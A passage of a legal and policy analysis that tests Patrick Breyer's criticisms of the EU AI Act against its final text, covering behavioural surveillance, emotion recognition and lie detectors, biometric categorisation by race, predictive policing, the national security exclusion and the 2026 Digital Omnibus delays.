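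Schabacher and Spallinger (2025) argue in *Human Activity Recognition* that behaviour recognition extends gatekeeping from its traditional role of deciding who may enter a place to controlling how people behave there. This helps explain why anonymity does not answer Breyer's objection, since a guard can ask someone to leave a square for lying on a bench without learning their name.

Cameras have filmed public places for decades, as a defender could point out, but until now hardly anyone looked at most of the footage. SNCF has 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen operators, so much conduct went unnoticed. Software can remove that limit, which is the railway's best argument for the technology and also a reason to take Breyer's worry seriously.

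The pressure to conform that a system creates should depend on what it is designed to detect. A system that reports only people on railway tracks discourages walking there, while one that learns what is statistically normal in a square and reports every deviation may discourage anything unusual. Breyer's argument is strong against open-ended searches for abnormality but weak against a short, published list of dangers. Most of the French list and Hamburg's kicks and punches are closer to such a short list, although a list can grow, and software that misclassifies hugging as strangling also reports behaviour that isn't on the list.

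The French evaluation offers some evidence against Breyer. In a survey for the Comité d'évaluation, a large majority said they would feel much safer around AI cameras, and also "perfectly at ease and free". In focus groups, most participants readily accepted surveillance in public, reasoning that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to fear. But 62% of those surveyed also expected AI cameras to make general surveillance commonplace, and 54% thought the cameras could lead to discrimination.

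These answers leave the conformity argument plausible but unproven, because the survey asked people how they would feel and did not observe what they did. Only one in five said they knew precisely what the Olympic trial involved, and people can hardly adjust their conduct to a system they don't understand. A national majority may also be the wrong group to ask. Breyer worries about protesters and people who live differently, and someone whose habits already match the norm gives up nothing by conforming. A better test would compare how such groups use a square before and after cameras are installed.

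### Predictive policing

Breyer appears to have published no argument of his own against predictive policing. He negotiated the 2021 resolution for his group and welcomed its adoption, so he presumably agreed with its opposition to crime prediction, but the reasons it gives are Parliament's. Other people led the campaign for a ban. The criminal justice organisation Fair Trials had called for one since 2021, and its statement *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing* quotes both of the AI Act's lead negotiators and the Social Democrat Birgit Sippel in support, but not Breyer.

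The police case for prediction is that it helps a force with too few officers decide where to send them. If burglars tend to strike again near a recent break-in, the force can patrol those streets in the following days. *Predictive Policing* (2019), an article in a journal of the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, describes such software as promising to forecast when and where the next offences will occur. According to Vieth-Ditlmann in *Automating Injustice*, German police and criminal justice authorities have increasingly used such methods in recent years, and prisons have been seeking to introduce them.

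Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* distinguishes forecasts about places from forecasts about people. A map of likely burglaries affects everyone in a neighbourhood a little, whereas a list of likely burglars can lead the police to visit a particular person. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, objected that predictive policing "goes against the presumption of innocence". His objection is more persuasive against lists than maps, since sending a patrol to a street does not accuse any particular resident.

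In 2021 Parliament objected mainly that software can find correlations in data but cannot establish causes or reliably predict what an individual will do. It also warned that the data reflect where the police have looked for crime. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but the police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 20 offences there and 10 in the second. A program trained on these records will rate the first district as twice as dangerous. If the police keep sending more patrols there, the next year's records will seem to confirm the forecast. The distortion should be smaller for offences such as burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

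The European Parliament relied on a visit to the United States in February 2020 as evidence that predictive policing fails. The police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the visiting members that they had phased out their predictive programmes because these were ineffective, had a discriminatory impact and failed in practice. Their testimony carries some weight because they had used the programmes themselves, but the resolution gives no figures. Parliament also credited the switch to community policing with a fall in crime without showing that one caused the other, although it had criticised the software for treating correlation as cause. The American experience is a reason to require European forces to prove that such programmes work before buying them, but it does not show that burglaries can never be forecast successfully.

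### Biometric categorisation

Breyer's record on biometric categorisation is even thinner. The clearest statement is the European Pirates' press release of May 2023, which gives no reasons for the ban. The 2021 resolution does not mention the practice by that name, but it calls for an end to police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance. That would cover a camera that sorts all passers-by by presumed ethnicity, but not software that an officer runs on a single photograph.

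Breyer's complaint that biometric surveillance "systematically discriminates against under-represented groups" was about mass surveillance in general, and he made it alongside the claim that such systems wrongly report innocent people. Categorisation raises a further problem, because even a system that guesses everyone's ethnicity correctly could help the police decide whom to stop on that basis.

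## Was Breyer right about how little the final AI Act prohibits?

Breyer was right that the AI Act lets governments monitor behaviour in public and use AI lie detectors on travellers and suspects. He was probably wrong about racial classification, which the Act prohibits with a badly worded exception for law enforcement. His statement was also too sweeping, because the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education also applies to governments.

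### The statement of March 2024

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Pirates had announced that they would vote against it. In *Pirates*, a press release from the day of the vote, Patrick Breyer said that facial recognition, "chilling monitoring of our behaviour", "racial classification of persons" and AI "video lie detector" technology would not be "off limits for EU governments, including illiberal governments such as Hungary's". He did not mention predictive policing.

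The Pirates opposed the law mainly because of facial recognition. Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance, but the Pirates believed the negotiators had agreed behind closed doors to regulate it instead. Breyer called the result an "instruction manual" for governments. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate who had drafted the culture and education committee's opinion on the Act, saw more merit in it. He was glad to have negotiated rules for software that monitors students during online exams and may mistake noise in a corridor for cheating. But he too concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives".

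Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, another press release on the final text, covers only facial recognition. His verdict on the other practices therefore consists of one sentence, for which he gave no legal reasoning.

### What changed in the trilogue

In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published a proposal the Council presented during the final negotiations in December 2023. The table compares it with Parliament's position and the final law.

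| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2023 | Final Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural surveillance | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, work and education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | As the Council proposed |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban for sensitive or protected characteristics, except in approved therapies | Ban for listed characteristics such as race and religion, unless they have a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Ban for the same list, except for labelling or filtering datasets and for some law enforcement uses |
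| Predictive policing | Ban on forecasts about people or groups from profiling, traits, location or past criminal behaviour | Ban on putting someone under investigation solely because of a forecast | Ban on forecasts about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |

The governments got almost everything they wanted on emotion recognition. Parliament dropped its proposed ban on police and border authorities using the technology, and the final text follows the Council's wording almost exactly.

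Parliament did better on crime prediction, where the final ban applies to the forecast itself. The Council wanted to prohibit the police only from opening an investigation into someone solely because of a forecast, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment. Under that wording, the police could have compiled a list of likely burglars and visited everyone on it, as long as they opened no investigation.

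The Council also failed to get its exception for biometric categorisation linked to a specific crime, which it had justified by citing religiously and politically motivated offences. Its text would have prohibited only the use of these three kinds of system, while the final law also prohibits companies from selling them for the banned purposes. The Pirates' complaint that the trilogue "completely changed" Parliament's position is therefore fair for emotion recognition in policing but exaggerated for the other two practices.

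Parliament's negotiators were divided. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes that the liberal Dragoș Tudorache seems to have supported the Council's demands at least temporarily, while the Social Democrat Brando Benifei opposed them.

### Monitoring of behaviour

Breyer is correct that Article 5 does not ban analysing how people behave in public. Parliament had voted down his amendment before the trilogue, so its negotiators had no such ban to defend.

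The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) support Breyer's view. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The Commission considers it lawful under Article 5 to use software that picks out suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd as a sign that someone is about to commit a crime, if a person meaningfully reviews the result before anyone acts on it. It also considers that Article 5 allows crowd-control software that measures the general noise and mood of a place, and normally even software that looks for angry faces.

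The crowd example relies on a generous interpretation of Article 5, which exempts software that supports a human assessment "already based on" objective facts linked to a crime. In a crowd, the software may flag somebody before an officer has noticed them, so there may be no earlier assessment for it to support, and a court could take a stricter view.

Some of these systems may not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition and assessments of whether a person will offend, but not behaviour analysis as such. A program that reports people walking the wrong way through a station doesn't infer an emotion or a criminal intention. It would probably fall outside both the prohibitions and the high-risk duties, so Breyer could have made his point more strongly.

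### AI lie detectors

Breyer was also right about the use of lie detection that concerned him most. The Act prohibits emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions. The European Commission cites lie detectors as an example of emotion recognition in law enforcement and treats emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes "polygraphs or similar tools", once for the police and once for migration, asylum and border control. The Council had proposed deleting both entries because the general entry on emotion recognition already covered them.

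The Act would therefore allow a successor to iBorderCtrl if its supplier and the border authority fulfilled the duties for high-risk systems. Developing one would be even easier, because the Act does not apply to research before a system reaches the market. It does apply to tests in real-world conditions, such as a pilot with real travellers.

The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education, and it is hard to see why. In a recital, the legislators cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, and they justified the ban by the imbalance of power in those two settings. Both reasons apply at a border, where a traveller has no more power over the guard than an employee has over a manager. A defender of the law could argue that border security matters more than staff management. That would be a reason to accept some intrusion, but it would not make the software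 any better at recognising lies.

Breyer's wording is still too broad, because governments also employ people and run schools. The Act's bans apply to public authorities that use AI, and the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include job applicants, trainees and volunteers. A ministry may not use a video lie detector on job candidates, and a state university may not use one on its students. The Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly, limiting "safety reasons" to protecting life and health, so a public employer could not use emotion recognition to investigate theft.

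It is unclear whether the workplace ban covers systems that infer intentions. The ban mentions only "emotions", while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes "intentions". The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too. If a court disagreed, a supplier could argue that its product detects an intention to deceive without inferring any emotion.

Breyer's charge that the Act legitimises surveillance also needs qualifying for lie detectors. According to another recital, classifying a system such as a polygraph as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws, so police would still have to comply with data protection law and national rules on interrogation. The Act neither bans police lie detectors nor authorises them, which leaves the decision largely to national governments, as Breyer feared.

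### Racial classification

Breyer's claim about race is the weakest on his list. Article 5 prohibits systems that categorise individuals by using their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. An exception at the end of the provision allows the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". His claim can be true of the police only if this exception is very broad.

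On a broad reading, the words after "or" form a separate exception. The police could then categorise anyone by any characteristic, and Article 5 would not prohibit a police camera that sorted pedestrians by presumed race.

On a narrow reading, the whole exception only covers sorting data that an authority already holds lawfully. A recital gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The European Commission adopts this reading. In its example, investigators may filter a collection of suspected child abuse images by age, gender, eye colour or scars to identify victims and connect cases.

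The narrow reading is more convincing. The legislators based the restrictions on police use of biometric categorisation on a specific EU power over data protection, which they would hardly have needed if the ban did not apply to the police. EU data protection rules for law enforcement separately prohibit profiling that leads to racial discrimination. Still, a government could find some support for the broad reading in the wording, and the Commission's interpretation does not bind it.

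Even the narrow reading leaves a gap. The Commission considers it prohibited to infer a person's race from their voice, but not to categorise people by skin colour. This distinction makes sense in medicine, where skin colour can matter for diagnosing cancer, but it is much less reassuring in policing. Officers who wanted to find black people in a crowd could tell the software to search for dark skin without asking it to infer race. They might break anti-discrimination law, but on the Commission's interpretation they would not break this ban.

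Breyer claimed that the law would not prohibit racial classification at all, which is true only on the less convincing reading of the exception. He could have argued more narrowly that the law still allows some ways of sorting people by race.

### Crime prediction

Predictive policing would have fitted badly into Breyer's list, because the Act prohibits part of it and the ban applies directly to the police. Article 5 prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A recital lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of these characteristics.

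Much depends on the word "solely". A police force might try to avoid the ban by adding one more piece of information to the profile. The European Commission replies that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". It would normally regard the following systems as prohibited:

- software that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status
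- a police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high risk score
- a tax authority's program that searches for likely criminals among all taxpayers using traits such as dual nationality.

Forecasts that start from established facts remain lawful. The Commission's examples include software that helps decide whether to release a prisoner early, and a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain someone accused of a serious crime. The judge's tool may use age group, income and employment as well as criminal history. The accusation is the factual starting point, but the software still predicts future conduct partly from the kind of personal characteristics the recital warns against.

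The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, because they do not assess a particular person. But if the software uses a neighbourhood's score to judge whether a resident is likely to offend, the Commission treats the result as a forecast about that person, which the ban can cover.

The final text is narrower than Parliament's in two more ways. It does not cover administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations, and it does not list past criminal behaviour as a prohibited basis for a forecast. The Act's high-risk list does mention past criminal behaviour, so a program that ranks convicted burglars by their risk of reoffending is probably lawful with safeguards. The ban therefore stops the police from treating people as future criminals merely because of who they are, but still allows much predictive policing.

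### National security

Breyer's sentence is literally true of intelligence services. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act. An intelligence service may therefore use even a system that infers race without breaching Article 5. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private company that runs the system for the service.

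This does not exempt the police. The European Commission says the Act covers preventing and investigating crime, even when the aim is to protect public security. The same applies to Europol and Frontex, the EU's border agency. A company that offers one system to both police and intelligence customers must also comply.

Terrorism makes this boundary hard to draw. The Court of Justice counts preventing terrorism as part of national security, but the police also investigate terrorism as a crime. A government could try to keep a lie detector outside the Act by giving it to its intelligence service. However, the Court has held that national security does not by itself exempt a state from EU law, and the Act would apply if the service shared the system with the police. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the service had done so.

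### How others judged the law

Breyer's opponents had a reasonable case. Henning reports that Parliament's negotiators, the Council's negotiators and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen all celebrated the December deal. Parliament had won three bans that were not in the Commission's original proposal, although each covers only part of the practice. Breyer instead compared the law with Parliament's position of June 2023, which included a protection against emotion recognition by police and border guards that the final law left out.

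AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, shared part of Breyer's criticism. Its head of policy, Angela Müller, told Henning that the member states seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, was more cautious, saying it remained to be seen how the rules would work in practice. Henning noted that the deal contained more prohibitions than the Commission had proposed, but also detailed loopholes. His assessment is close to Breyer's, but he did not claim, as Breyer did, that nothing on the list would be off limits.

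### Changes since 2024

Legislators have since amended Article 5 without adding any of the bans Breyer wanted. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These rules took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amendment left the wording on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and crime prediction unchanged.

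The Omnibus matters to Breyer's verdict mainly because of its delays. It postpones the high-risk duties for biometrics, policing and border control from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

If a border authority introduces an AI lie detector in November 2027 and the design stays the same, the authority can use it for more than two and a half years before having to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight. The European Union also extends this grace period to further units of the same model, so the authority could buy more after December 2027 on the same terms. Other laws would still apply during that time.

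The people tested also might not know about it. Since August 2026, the Act has required users of emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, except when the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

The European Union justified the postponement by the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. The missing authorities are also a problem for the prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025 and need someone to enforce them. Under the Act, a breach of Article 5 can lead to a fine of up to 35 million euros, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. A government could therefore exempt its police from fines for using a system that Article 5 prohibits.
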